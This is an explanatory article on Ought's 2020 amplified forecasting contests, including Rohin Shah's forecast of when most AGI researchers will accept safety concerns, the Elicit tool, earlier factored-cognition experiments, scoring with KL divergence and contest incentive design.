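# Ought's 2020 amplified forecasting contests and the Elicit forecasting tool

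## What is amplified forecasting, and why did Ought try it?

Amplified forecasting extends one expert's judgment with the work of other people. The expert states a forecast. Others then supply arguments and evidence, and predict the forecast the expert would make after considering all of it. If their predictions are good enough, the expert can usually adopt them without reviewing the material. Ought, a non-profit research group, tried the method twice in the summer of 2020. One contest, on the online forum LessWrong, concerned the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's view of when most researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) will agree with safety concerns. The other, recorded in *Amplified forecasting* (2020) on the public forecasting site Metaculus, concerned how much computation Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, would expect the largest machine-learning training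 run before 2030 to use.

### Delegating questions that nobody can check

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, described its aim as finding ways to use machine learning for deliberation. In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller illustrated the difficulty with the example of a person who wears glasses and is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. The person can consult many experts, human or machine, but suppose the experts care only about the score or payment the person gives their answers. One expert advises against surgery because the risks outweigh the benefits, and another recommends it because it will pay for itself over ten years. The person cannot tell which answer is better. Waiting for the outcome takes years, and someone still has to interpret it. Checking the experts' reasoning is also hard because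 the person lacks their knowledge.

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a training method for such cases, called iterated amplification. A human H splits a hard question into subquestions, passes these to copies of an AI system X, and combines the answers. Amplify^H(X) is the paper's notation for H and the copies working together. X then learns to predict this team's answers. At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H manages alone. Once X can handle simple questions, H and X together can answer slightly harder ones, X learns those, and the cycle repeats. The method works only if hard questions can be broken into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of a human to split the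 questions. They acknowledged that this left open whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

Ought, with Paul Christiano on its board, set out to investigate that with human participants. It called the approach factored cognition, which means solving a hard thinking task by splitting it into small parts, each done by someone who sees little of the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018) describes a design in which a participant receives one question and a scratchpad, and has perhaps 15 minutes to answer the question or pose subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person, so the questions form a tree. Because every step is short and written down, a machine learning system could in principle learn to imitate the steps one at a time. Ought expected difficulty with problems that normally require people to build up concepts over weeks, such as an exercise halfway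 through a mathematics textbook.

### What the experiments with people found

Ought (2018) reported that in the first trials, groups working in pieces took at least one to two hours to answer reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes. In a second set of trials, participants each worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. After 281 attempts, they had solved 4 of 40 puzzles. Some participants could not have solved such puzzles alone either, so splitting the work may not have caused the low success rate.

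In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting up the production of an answer to factored evaluation, which splits up the judgment of an expert's work. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the reasons. Splitting up production required enormous trees of work, and judging an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a finished Sudoku. Where experts can already produce good answers, there is also little point in recreating their ability by combining small pieces of work.

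The 2019 experiments were run as a game. A judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to convince the judge of a plausible false one. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge chose between two new answers. Neither expert could lie about quotations from the review, so the judges could rely on those. By October, more than 60 people were working a total of over 150 hours a week, and Ought wrote that it had not yet shown that the approach "works reliably". The trees of questions still grew too large. One ran for over two months, with 22 participants and 195 assignments, and never produced a final answer.

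Ought (2020) published fuller results that January in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The same person then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second reader added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges who had not read the review saw single steps and estimated how likely each was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

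The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 claims, 24 of which were true. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The result is fragile because Ought chose its rule for combining the judgments after seeing the data. Accuracy fell to 55% under another reasonable rule, which required the median judgment to exceed 75%. The rule mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing claims that the experts had written to be false.

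Adding a layer of subclaims also made little difference. Arguments that went straight from quotation to claim reached 65%, and Ought did not establish that the deeper version was better. This is discouraging for factored cognition, which is supposed to let people handle harder questions by splitting them further. Some of the errors suggest why this is difficult. One false claim said that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". A reader of the whole review would have gathered that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but the clues were too scattered to fit in a short quotation.

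### Forecasts as something to delegate

Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for judgmental forecasting. Judgmental forecasts rest mainly on human reasoning rather than on a statistical model fitted to past data. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) places most real forecasts between the two. At the statistical end, Google's algorithms predict advertising revenue in 30-second increments. Nearer the judgmental end, Alex Beal estimated how likely the US Supreme Court was to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, using probabilities based on Beal's beliefs about President Trump and the court. Forecasts of rare events, such as a new technology or a geopolitical crisis, have to rely mostly on judgment because there is too little data to train a model.

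A forecast also suited Ought's purpose because it puts an opinion into a form that others can compare with their own. In Elicit, forecasters expressed their opinions as a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they considered each possible value. Ngo (2020), in a talk for Ought, demonstrated the tool by asking how many of ten favourite companies would offer someone a job after a master's degree. The user first set the bounds, here zero and ten. In the example, earlier graduates had typically received one to three offers, so the user entered that range as a bin with a probability attached. The user then raised the probability of one to two offers because of the weak pandemic economy, and gave a little more to three or four in case a change of course made the degree more marketable. A smoothing option turned the bins into a curve. Elicit then displayed what the entries implied,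 in this case a median of 1.8 offers. If that looked too low, the user adjusted the bins.

Users could enter percentiles instead of bins, and attach notes to either to record their reasons. According to Ought, Elicit could fit a curve to the bins even if they overlapped or did not add up to 100%, so users did not need to know whether their belief was, say, lognormal. A saved distribution, called a snapshot, had its own link. A friend could open the question, build their own curve and send it back, and Elicit would show where the two differed most and propose a bet.

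The simplest way to delegate a forecast is to ask someone else to make it. Ought also tried this. In *Delegate a forecast*, posted in July 2020, its staff offered to spend up to an hour on any question a reader sent in. A parent asked when their daughter's passport would arrive and got a distribution with a median of 3 October. The passport came on 7 August. One miss is little evidence about the forecaster's skill, but it does illustrate that the person asking had no way to tell beforehand how far to trust the answer.

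### The method, step by step

Amplified forecasting keeps the asker's own judgment as the standard. The person whose later view others try to predict is the target expert. Ought set out the procedure when it announced the contest on Shah's forecast:

1. The target expert spends about 30 minutes turning present beliefs into a distribution, the prior, and writes down the reasoning behind it.
2. Other people post arguments, sources and distributions intended to change the expert's mind.
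3. They also predict the posterior, which is the distribution the expert will hold after reading everything.
4. The expert reads the contributions, spends two to five hours forming the actual posterior, and so reveals whose prediction was closest.

The method saves time by leaving out the fourth step for most questions. Ought imagined that in real use Shah would do the full evaluation for 1 question in 10. For the other nine, he would skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted posterior as his own view. Ten questions would then take him one evaluation of 120 to 300 minutes, an average of 12 to 30 minutes per question, plus the skimming. If he also spent 30 minutes writing a prior for each question, the average would rise to between 42 and 60 minutes, compared with two and a half to five and a half hours if he did everything himself. These figures leave out the contributors' hours, and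 someone has to give contributors a reason to put in that time.

For this to work, contributors must not know in advance which questions the expert will evaluate, or they could neglect the rest. The reward must also grow as evaluations become rarer. A prize paid on one question in ten must be ten times as large as one paid on every question to be worth the same on average.

Nobody learns for decades who was right about a long-range forecast, but a contributor to the Shah contest could learn within weeks how well he or she had predicted Shah. The drawback is that the contributor was predicting Shah's views, not the world. Ought described the target as what Shah would think if he had more evidence and arguments but still followed the principles of reasoning he was unlikely to revise during a comment thread. Any mistake in those principles would therefore carry over into even a perfectly accurate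 prediction of his views.

### The Foretold experiment

Before Ought's contests, Gooen (2018) had suggested in *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* that people, and later AI systems, could predict the results of intensive evaluations of things like research papers or charitable projects, so that a scarce evaluator's judgment could cover more of them. Ozzie Gooen had worked on factored cognition at Ought earlier that year. A trial on the prediction platform Foretold followed, with results published in December 2019 as *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. When Ought launched the Shah contest, it cited this line of work as similar in spirit.

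The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", which test a book's reliability by investigating a few of its claims. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, and added an eleventh about the book's overall reliability. One of the ten was that, before industrialisation, Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's did. She spent three minutes forming each prior. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She investigated 8 of the 10 claims, chosen at random, in six hours. She could use the sources the forecasters had found, but the organisers removed the forecasters' opinions and probabilities from the notes she saw. Afterwards she read the full comments and changed none of her verdicts.

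Nineteen forecasters were recruited through effective altruism events and forecasting sites. The average of their predictions earned a logarithmic score of about −0.5, where zero is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that is roughly the score for giving 70% to the outcome that occurs, since the base-2 logarithm of 0.7 is −0.51. Van Nostrand's own priors scored about −4, as did paid crowdworkers from an online platform. That is comparable to giving 5% to an event that happens. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim.

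The scores probably overstate the forecasters' knowledge of history. A logarithmic scoring rule penalises overconfidence heavily, and a prior written in three minutes can easily be too narrow. The organisers suggested that much of the gain may have come from widening the distributions, which depends more on caution than on research. The comparison with the crowdworkers is even weaker, because the organisers added that group only after the main trial had ended and its members did not know whose verdicts they were predicting.

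Counting the value of everyone's time, a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, excluding the hours the organisers spent running the trial. The organisers had not tried to make it efficient, and they called it an exploration instead of a rigorous experiment. They also doubled the forecasters' payments after seeing the results, because the original scoring was too harsh.

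Two of their other caveats also apply to Ought's contests. The results are informative only to the extent that one trusts the evaluator. The forecasters chose the sources that Van Nostrand worked from, so they may have steered her towards the verdicts they predicted. The organisers hoped that a judge with time for 10 claims could one day support forecasts on 100. But she investigated 8 of the 10 claims here, so the trial did not test forecasting when only a small share of claims is checked, which is how the method would save work.

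## What happened in the two contests?

The contest on Shlegeris's forecast came first, and little record of it survives. Metaculus opened the question on 30 June 2020 and closed it on 8 July. The question was due to resolve on 26 July, with Shlegeris's "informed prediction" of the computation as the answer.

Twenty-three people took part. Their combined forecast had a median of 12.3, with half the probability between 9.0 and 16.4, and 6.2% above 30, the top of the range. Metaculus lists these numbers without a unit, so readers cannot convert them into an amount of computation. The question resolved as "ambiguous", meaning it ended without a clear answer. Neither Ought nor Shlegeris appears to have published a reason for this, or a posterior. Without a posterior, nobody can tell how well the forecasters predicted Shlegeris, so the evidence about the method has to come from the contest on Shah's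 forecast.

### The question Shah chose

Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, chose his question for a practical reason. A company will pay for a safer technique only if its decision-makers believe the risk is real, and its senior researchers shape that belief. A government considering regulation will probably defer to prestigious experts too. Shah limited the question to researchers working on AGI because a company that knows it can build AGI will probably ignore people who think it impossible. He was more interested in what would influence the date than in the date itself.

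Ought's announcement made the question precise by describing an imaginary survey. Every year Shah would talk to 2,000 top AI researchers: the 1,000 best paid in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia. He would then answer three questions about each of them:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Does this person broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does this person agree that at least one concern remains unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI before solving it?

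Forecasters had to predict when at least half of the researchers doing AGI-related work would both understand the safety community's concerns and agree with them. For example, if 800 of the 2,000 researchers worked on AGI, at least 400 would have to meet both conditions. An AGI researcher who favoured caution but had never learned what the concerns were would count as a no.

In 2020, Shah would have looked for an understanding of three ideas. Reward gaming happens when an AI system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. Instrumental convergence happens when systems with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Value learning means trying to have a machine learn what people want, which is hard to do reliably. Shah left out inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goal its designers trained it for, because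 the safety community had not yet agreed on its importance.

If the share never reached half, the answer counted as "after 2100", a category that combined very different futures. Superintelligent AGI might kill everyone before researchers agreed, or it might prove so benevolent that everyone decided there had been nothing to worry about.

Shah stayed out of the discussion until the contest closed on 31 July. He told entrants to resolve any ambiguity by assuming what they thought he would assume, so they had to predict how he would interpret his question as well as how he would answer it. One commenter pointed out that "building" superintelligent AGI could mean anything from theoretical work to the last phase of training a finished system. The commenter expected almost no AGI researcher to agree to stop the theoretical work, but thought that well over half would already agree to delay the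 final training. After the contest closed, Shah replied that he had meant something like the final training.

Ought offered two prizes of $200 in gift cards. One was for the snapshot closest to Shah's posterior, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The other was for a comment that changed his thinking. Shah would score every comment from 0 to 5, and Ought would draw the winner at random, weighted so that a comment with a score of 5 had five times the chance of one with a score of 1.

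### Shah's prior

Shah's 30 minutes of reasoning centred on warning shots, meaning AI failures striking enough to make many researchers take safety concerns more seriously. He gave a 0.1% probability that half of AGI researchers already agreed with these concerns. He gave about 1% to a warning shot within the next year, for example from GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had just released.

Shah's median estimate for AI with roughly human-level reasoning was 20 years away, and he expected significant warning shots a few years earlier. He expected concern to then spread from influential researchers to the rest of the field over one to ten years. He thought this could happen quickly because the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had had fairly large effects, and because fairness and bias had soon become mainstream topics, though he admitted he would have liked more examples. He combined these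 estimates and got a median of about 20 years for agreement as well.

Shah also gave a 25% chance that researchers would never agree. Of this, 10% was for futures without a significant warning shot before superintelligent AI, for instance because progress might be too sudden, or because safety techniques might work well on earlier systems and then fail on AGI. The other 15% was for futures in which too few researchers changed their minds, consensus took far too long, or the surveyed researchers paid no attention to safety. He added 10% for other possibilities, such as AGI arriving after 2100, which brought the total for "after 2100 or never" to 35%.

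The 20-year median applied only to futures in which researchers eventually agreed. Shah gave about a 35% chance of agreement within 20 years and a 30% chance of agreement between then and 2100. The median of the whole distribution therefore fell after 2040. He adjusted the curve in Elicit until it fitted these figures and looked roughly lognormal, with a long tail towards later dates.

### Had researchers already agreed?

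Many commenters thought Shah had put too little probability on the present and the next few years. Amandango, who posted on Ought's behalf, cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which 36% of 72 AGI workshop attendees expected human-level machine intelligence to be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Amandango also cited Seth Baum, who examined 45 AGI projects in 2017 and found 12 actively working on safety and only 2 dismissing the concerns, although 28 had not stated a position.

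An intern at Ought added figures from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Seventy per cent thought the computer scientist Stuart Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem in his argument about the dangers of advanced AI. Only 8.4% thought working on it was more valuable than working on other problems in the field.

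Shah told Amandango that this sort of evidence did not really measure what he wanted, because many people favor caution with any important technology and will say that AGI might be bad without much understanding of why. He also doubted, with low confidence, that the people in those studies overlapped much with the researchers in his question. The intern had suspected that more researchers would fail the test of understanding than the test of agreement, and Shah agreed. Four years later, in a comment on Ought's copy of the announcement on the AI Alignment Forum, he still considered understanding the bottleneck.

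Another commenter relied on impressions of AGI researchers instead of surveys. The commenter argued that most researchers probably already knew about reward gaming, and that they would readily agree to fix safety problems before building superintelligent AGI because they thought it was far enough away for practical fixes to arrive in time. Shah objected that his question required researchers to understand three ideas, and reward gaming was only one of them. He still moved his forecast slightly earlier, partly because this commenter and another who agreed both dealt with more AGI researchers than he did.

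Shah had already thought about most of the commenter's other points and found it hard to update on them. When someone says that a familiar consideration should make a forecast earlier, the forecaster can't tell whether they have already given it enough weight. Shah wrote that it would have been easier to update if the commenter had used the consideration to reach an absolute probability for a given number of years ahead. He could then have seen how much weight a better-connected person gave to the same argument.

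One entrant estimated the current share, starting with Google Scholar's 20 most-cited AI researchers. About nine seemed to qualify, and the entrant guessed that seven of those would agree with the concerns. After allowing for bias in the sample, the entrant gave a 65% chance that the share would reach half within a couple of years. But the entrant had misread the formula and counted only people who already understood the concerns, leaving out AGI researchers who didn't understand them. The revised estimate of the current share was about a third.

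The same entrant suggested that interviewers and colleagues often ask prominent researchers about AI safety, which gives those researchers a reason to read about it. Shah had not considered this and doubted it was a major factor, but it moved him slightly towards an earlier date.

The most direct challenge to the figure of 0.1% was about calibration, or whether events given a certain probability happen about that often. An entrant argued that Shah probably lacked the information and forecasting skill to be that confident. In the entrant's own experiments, judgments described as "I'd be very surprised if I were wrong" had been right about 95% of the time. Shah agreed that 0.1% was "way too confident". He had remembered intending to put 1%, and when he reread his notes he could not explain the lower number.

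Benjamin Rachbach, who worked at Ought and so could not win a prize, gave a 25% chance that researchers already met the test. One of his reasons was that a researcher new to the subject could learn enough in 30 minutes of reading. Shah thought an hour more likely, but he mainly objected that researchers had to want to do the reading and then find the right sources among a thousand blog posts. He considered both strong reasons to think the test was not yet met.

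### Which researchers count?

Ethan Perez argued for a later date. He divided AGI researchers by whether they worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In his experience, many people at laboratories focused on reinforcement learning, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed with safety concerns, but researchers in natural language processing, who mostly train systems on text without such rewards, hardly understood those concerns. He looked through the 100 most-cited researchers in natural language processing and recognised only one who was probably sympathetic. He found much the same in computer vision.

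The division mattered because Perez expected more than half of AGI-related researchers to keep working outside reinforcement learning. If a future version of GPT could become AGI without reinforcement learning, the people building language models would have to agree with the concerns too. Perez thought they would need a vivid demonstration in their own kind of system, and only very advanced AI could provide one. He suggested shifting Shah's whole distribution later by about five years.

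Shah called this an important point that he had not considered. He accepted it as a reason to lower the probability for the next five to ten years, but he did not accept the five-year shift. He expected that as AGI came closer, it would become clearer which fields mattered, and safety advocates would adapt their arguments to those fields. He also confirmed that he interpreted AGI-related work broadly, so many of the language researchers would count.

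### How quickly could opinion change?

Another commenter questioned whether agreement would come from reasoned debate. People in a close community often change their beliefs together, out of fear or social pressure, as happened with office closures early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The evidence for closing had existed for some time, but once enough people treated the danger as real, others risked disapproval for not doing the same. The commenter called this a belief cascade, and thought it could bring agreement sooner and more suddenly than Shah's prior implied. A demonstration might start one even if it had little to do with the actual risk.

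Shah thought the point was important but had already included it. When he wrote about concern spreading through the field, he was imagining compelling demonstrations, and did not assume they would be closely connected to the real reasons for worry. He gave a similar answer to an entrant who listed four reasons for optimism, including that 50% was a low bar and that public discussion of AI safety would grow. The only reason new to him was that younger researchers seemed more likely to share the concerns.

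Different expectations about warning shots also led to a disagreement about the shape of the curve. The entrant who had examined the 20 most-cited researchers thought that each of the next few years should have a roughly constant chance of bringing agreement, since a conference speech or a runaway recommendation algorithm could come at any time. Shah expected the chance to start near zero and rise, because consensus takes time and current AI systems did not seem capable enough to produce a convincing warning shot.

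Laplace's rule of succession can be used to estimate such chances without a detailed model. If something has not happened in n years, the rule gives it a probability of 1/(n + 2) of happening in the next year. One entrant proposed counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, often treated as the start of AI research. By 2020, there had been 64 years without agreement, which gives 1/66, or about 1.5%. Shah replied that one could equally count from 2014, when Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which Shah considered the first real attempt to reach the AI community. Six years without agreement gives 1/8, or 12.5%. The result depended too heavily on the starting date for the rule to settle the matter.

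The same entrant warned against reading too much into any one piece of evidence, and quoted a study of eight professional horse-race predictors. Their average accuracy was no better with 40 pieces of information than with 5, but their confidence rose. The entrant used this to argue for long tails, meaning more probability on very early and very late dates, and Shah agreed.

### Routes to "never"

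Rachbach separately considered how the condition might remain unmet in 2100. He gave 50% to a global catastrophe that left nobody thinking about AI safety, and 30% to AGI succeeding without the agreement. He gave 10% to a change of outlook that made the concerns irrelevant, for example if most people became convinced that nobody would ever build AGI. The other routes he listed were less likely or unspecified. He did not add the figures up because several routes could occur together. His overall estimate was 60%.

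Shah disagreed with the largest number in Rachbach's argument, the probability of catastrophe. He put the risk of a catastrophe before both AGI and 2100 at roughly 10%. Even so, Rachbach's comment led him to put more probability on "after 2100 or never".

### The posterior and the winners

Shah raised the probability that researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability that they would agree after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. The probability in between fell from about 65% to 57%. Ought described the new distribution as somewhat more optimistic and more uncertain. The published changes support "more uncertain" better than "more optimistic", since the probability of agreement after 2100 or never rose more than the probability that researchers already agreed. Any overall gain in optimism must have come from how Shah distributed the remaining 57%.

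Perez won the prize for the most accurate prediction. He had argued for a later date himself, and he thought his concerns outweighed some of the other commenters' arguments. But he expected Shah to become more optimistic, because the other comments mostly argued for earlier agreement.

He divided Shah's prior into five periods and multiplied the probability in each by a factor. He assumed that Shah would not change his mind much, and based the factors on the number of comments and their votes. For example, he multiplied the probability for the earliest period by four because many popular comments said that the probability before 2022 was too low. Elicit then renormalised the results so that they again added up to 100%.

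The table shows the calculation using Perez's factors. The prior follows Shah's notes, with 35% of the probability before about 2040, 30% between then and 2100, and 35% later. The split of the first 35% into three periods is only illustrative.

| Period | Illustrative prior | Perez's factor | After multiplying | After renormalising |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2020–2022 | 1% | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9% |
| 2023–2032 | 14% | 1.2 | 16.8 | 16.4% |
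| 2033–2040 | 20% | 1.15 | 23.0 | 22.5% |
| 2041–2099 | 30% | 0.9 | 27.0 | 26.4% |
| 2100 or later | 35% | 0.9 | 31.5 | 30.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 102.3 | 100% |

Perez lowered the probability of agreement after 2100, while Shah raised it. Ought said Perez won partly because the other entrants had lowered it even more. He also stayed close to the shape of the prior, which helped because Shah changed his mind only modestly.

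Jacob Pfau won the prize for a comment that changed Shah's thinking. Ought chose the winner by a weighted draw, so another comment may have influenced Shah more.

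## How well did the method work?

Perez's prize shows only that his entry was closer to Shah's posterior than the other entries were. If all of them were far off, Shah would have been unwise to adopt even the best one. Judging the method requires measuring how close the entries were to his posterior and comparing them with a baseline.

### Measuring the distance

Ought compared entries by KL divergence. Let P be the expert's posterior and Q a forecaster's prediction of it, with the future divided into the same periods, or bins, in both. If P gives bin i the probability pᵢ and Q gives it qᵢ, then

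D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Each bin contributes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, weighted by the expert's probability. The total is zero if P and Q match in every bin, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 0.08 nats means the expert should expect Q to give the eventual outcome about 8% less probability than P does, on a geometric average.

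Shah's published figures are enough for a rough illustration with three bins. These are not the contest's scores, since Ought compared whole curves.

| Bin | Shah's posterior | Unchanged prior | Contribution (nats) | Prior with 1% in the first bin | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Already true | 3% | 0.1% | 0.102 | 1% | 0.033 |
| Later, by 2100 | 57% | 64.9% | −0.074 | 64% | −0.066 |
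| After 2100 or never | 40% | 35% | 0.053 | 35% | 0.053 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 | 100% | 0.020 |

Moving less than one percentage point into the first bin removes three-quarters of the distance. The logarithm responds to ratios, and 3% is 30 times 0.1%, while 40% is only 1.14 times 35%. One small bin can therefore dominate the score. Shah later called the 0.1% in this bin far too confident, having remembered it as 1%. A forecaster could have achieved most of the possible improvement by noticing that 0.1% looked like a slip, without predicting how Shah would respond to any other argument.

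The order of the two distributions also matters. With P and Q swapped, the divergence is 0.034 nats for the unchanged prior and 0.016 for the corrected one, so the slip makes much less difference. Ought said it would estimate the divergence "between" Shah's distribution and the entries, but didn't specify the order.

### Would predicting no change have won?

The obvious baseline is to submit Shah's prior, which takes no work and assumes he will not change his mind. If this does as well as the entries, the forecasters' predictions have added nothing, although their arguments may still have helped Shah.

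Ought announced the winner without giving scores, but Perez's multipliers allow a rough comparison. For the period after 2100, the largest of the five, the winning entry moved in the wrong direction, to about 31%, while Shah's figure was 40%.

Perez's entry made up for this at the early end of the range, where it gave 3.9% to 2020–2022. If Perez meant all of that as "already true", his entry is about 0.019 nats from Shah's posterior. If he only quadrupled Shah's 0.1%, the distance is about 0.058. Both distances are smaller than the unchanged prior's 0.081, but the smaller one only matches that of the prior with its slip corrected. On this crude evidence, Perez probably beat an unchanged copy of Shah's prior but may not have beaten a copy with that one number corrected.

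Other entries may have done worse than a prediction of no change. The Ought intern who cited the survey of conference authors put 8% on "already true" and cut "never" to 20%. Those figures are 0.115 nats from Shah's posterior if they are treated as a prediction of it, with the other 72% in between. The intern was not eligible for a prize, but Ought said that the other submissions also cut "never" by more than Perez did.

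Settling this would require the final snapshots as numbers, with Shah's prior and posterior in the same bins. Anyone could then score the prior as another entry. A fuller test would include a comparison in which the expert rethinks the question for the same two to five hours without reading any comments. People often change a 30-minute estimate when they return to it, so some of the change in Shah's estimate may have had nothing to do with the contributors. The test would also need several questions, because one contest cannot separate skill from luck.

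### Did the rules reward good predictions?

One entrant admitted to spending limited time and aiming for the best chance of first place rather than expected accuracy. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) why a single prize encourages this. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and another thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports 95%, she wins if it does happen, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

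Witkowski and colleagues prove that no forecasting competition that picks its winner without using chance can make honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. Their proof concerns yes-or-no events, whereas Shah's contest compared whole distributions. But an entrant who expects the others to submit similar forecasts has a comparable reason to submit a different one.

Their remedy is a lottery. With n forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, each one's chance of the prize is

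(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n

Ought could have tried a weighted draw for the forecasts, as it already did for its comment prize. If the draw were weighted by one minus the squared error, the forecaster who believes 80% would have a 50.5% chance of winning if she reported 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reported 95%. Honest reporting would give her better odds, but the prize would be nearly a coin toss. An hour of extra research would barely improve her chances, so the draw would weaken the reward for effort.

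A commenter also objected that the rules favoured late entries. Someone who waited could read everyone else's arguments and place a guess just to one side of a rival's. Ought replied that people could post several snapshots and update them as comments came in. This removed the penalty for entering early, but it did not stop anyone from undercutting a rival on the last day. Hiding the snapshots until the deadline would have prevented that. The arguments should stay visible, since the aim is to predict what Shah will think after reading them, and Perez's winning method relied on counting comments and votes.

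Some entrants also seem to have predicted their own views instead of Shah's. One complained that others were neglecting the distinction, and that some snapshots implied Shah would change his mind by an implausible amount. Ought had asked people to label any snapshot of their own beliefs, and several entrants kept the two apart. The entrant who had examined the 20 most-cited researchers posted separate curves for their own view and their prediction of Shah's, and gave only a one-in-three chance that the estimate would influence him much. The prize discouraged confusing the two, because an entry that ignored Shah's stubbornness was likely to lose. The mistake would be harder to avoid in a contest that didn't show entrants a prior.

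Letting the same people persuade and predict creates a conflict of interest. An entrant could predict a large change and then argue for it, leaving out anything on the other side. The comment prize did not prevent this, since it rewarded comments for changing Shah's mind whether or not they improved his forecast. The forecasters in the Foretold trial had also supplied the evaluator's sources. The danger seems to have been small in Shah's case, because he knew the subject well enough to reject weak arguments, and Perez won after arguing for a later date while predicting that Shah would move earlier. But an expert who knew less about a question would need more help from contributors and would be easier to mislead. Having one group write the arguments and another make the predictions would reduce the conflict but require more people.

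The wording of the question also caused trouble. The commenter who asked what counted as "building" superintelligent AGI saw a problem with counting only the final training, which Shah later confirmed was his reading. Researchers could agree that safety came first and carry on, because they could always say that the last step lay in the future. The ambiguity did limited damage to the contest, because everyone was predicting Shah's interpretation, but it makes the forecast less useful, since a high share of researchers could agree under his reading and might still change very little about what they do.

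### Predicting Shah and predicting the world

KL divergence measures how much worse Shah should expect to score by adopting someone's prediction, assuming his posterior is right. It does not test that assumption. If researchers come to agree in 2045, the 57% Shah gave to the period between the contest and 2100 would get a logarithmic score of −0.56. The intern's 72% would get a better score, −0.33, even though the intern predicted Shah's posterior poorly. If researchers never agree, Shah's 40% will score better than the intern's 20%.

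Experts can also be wrong as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks specialists about the future of AI. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the problems. Someone who had predicted the panel's median perfectly would have been off by about five years too.

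A predicted posterior is a forecast of what someone will believe, and it is easy to mistake for a forecast of the event itself. A similar confusion arose with LEAP, which asked its experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a given scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

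For a question that may take 80 years to resolve, an expert's considered opinion may be the best standard available. It is sensible to include some questions that resolve within months, to check the expert's own accuracy.

### Do most AGI researchers agree in 2026?

Shah's question is still open, although researchers have become more vocal. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. That comes close to meeting Shah's condition of agreement. The survey provides little evidence about his condition of understanding, which he and several commenters expected to be harder to meet.

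Field (2025) shows the gap between the two in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 63% (70% among academics) had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the three ideas Shah required, or had only heard the name. Someone can grasp the idea without knowing the term, so these people would not all fail Shah's test. But about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, which probably made it better informed than the field as a whole. The survey supports Shah's view of the bottleneck but doesn't measure his fraction, because only a tenth of those invited replied and they were not chosen for their pay or citations.

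Other surveys give very different impressions because their questions differ. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked thousands of researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. A researcher could put misinformation first and still think that nobody should build superintelligent AGI yet, so these low figures do not imply disagreement with Shah's third condition. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 authors in 2023 and found that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But a researcher could estimate a high risk without knowing the safety community's reasons for doing so.

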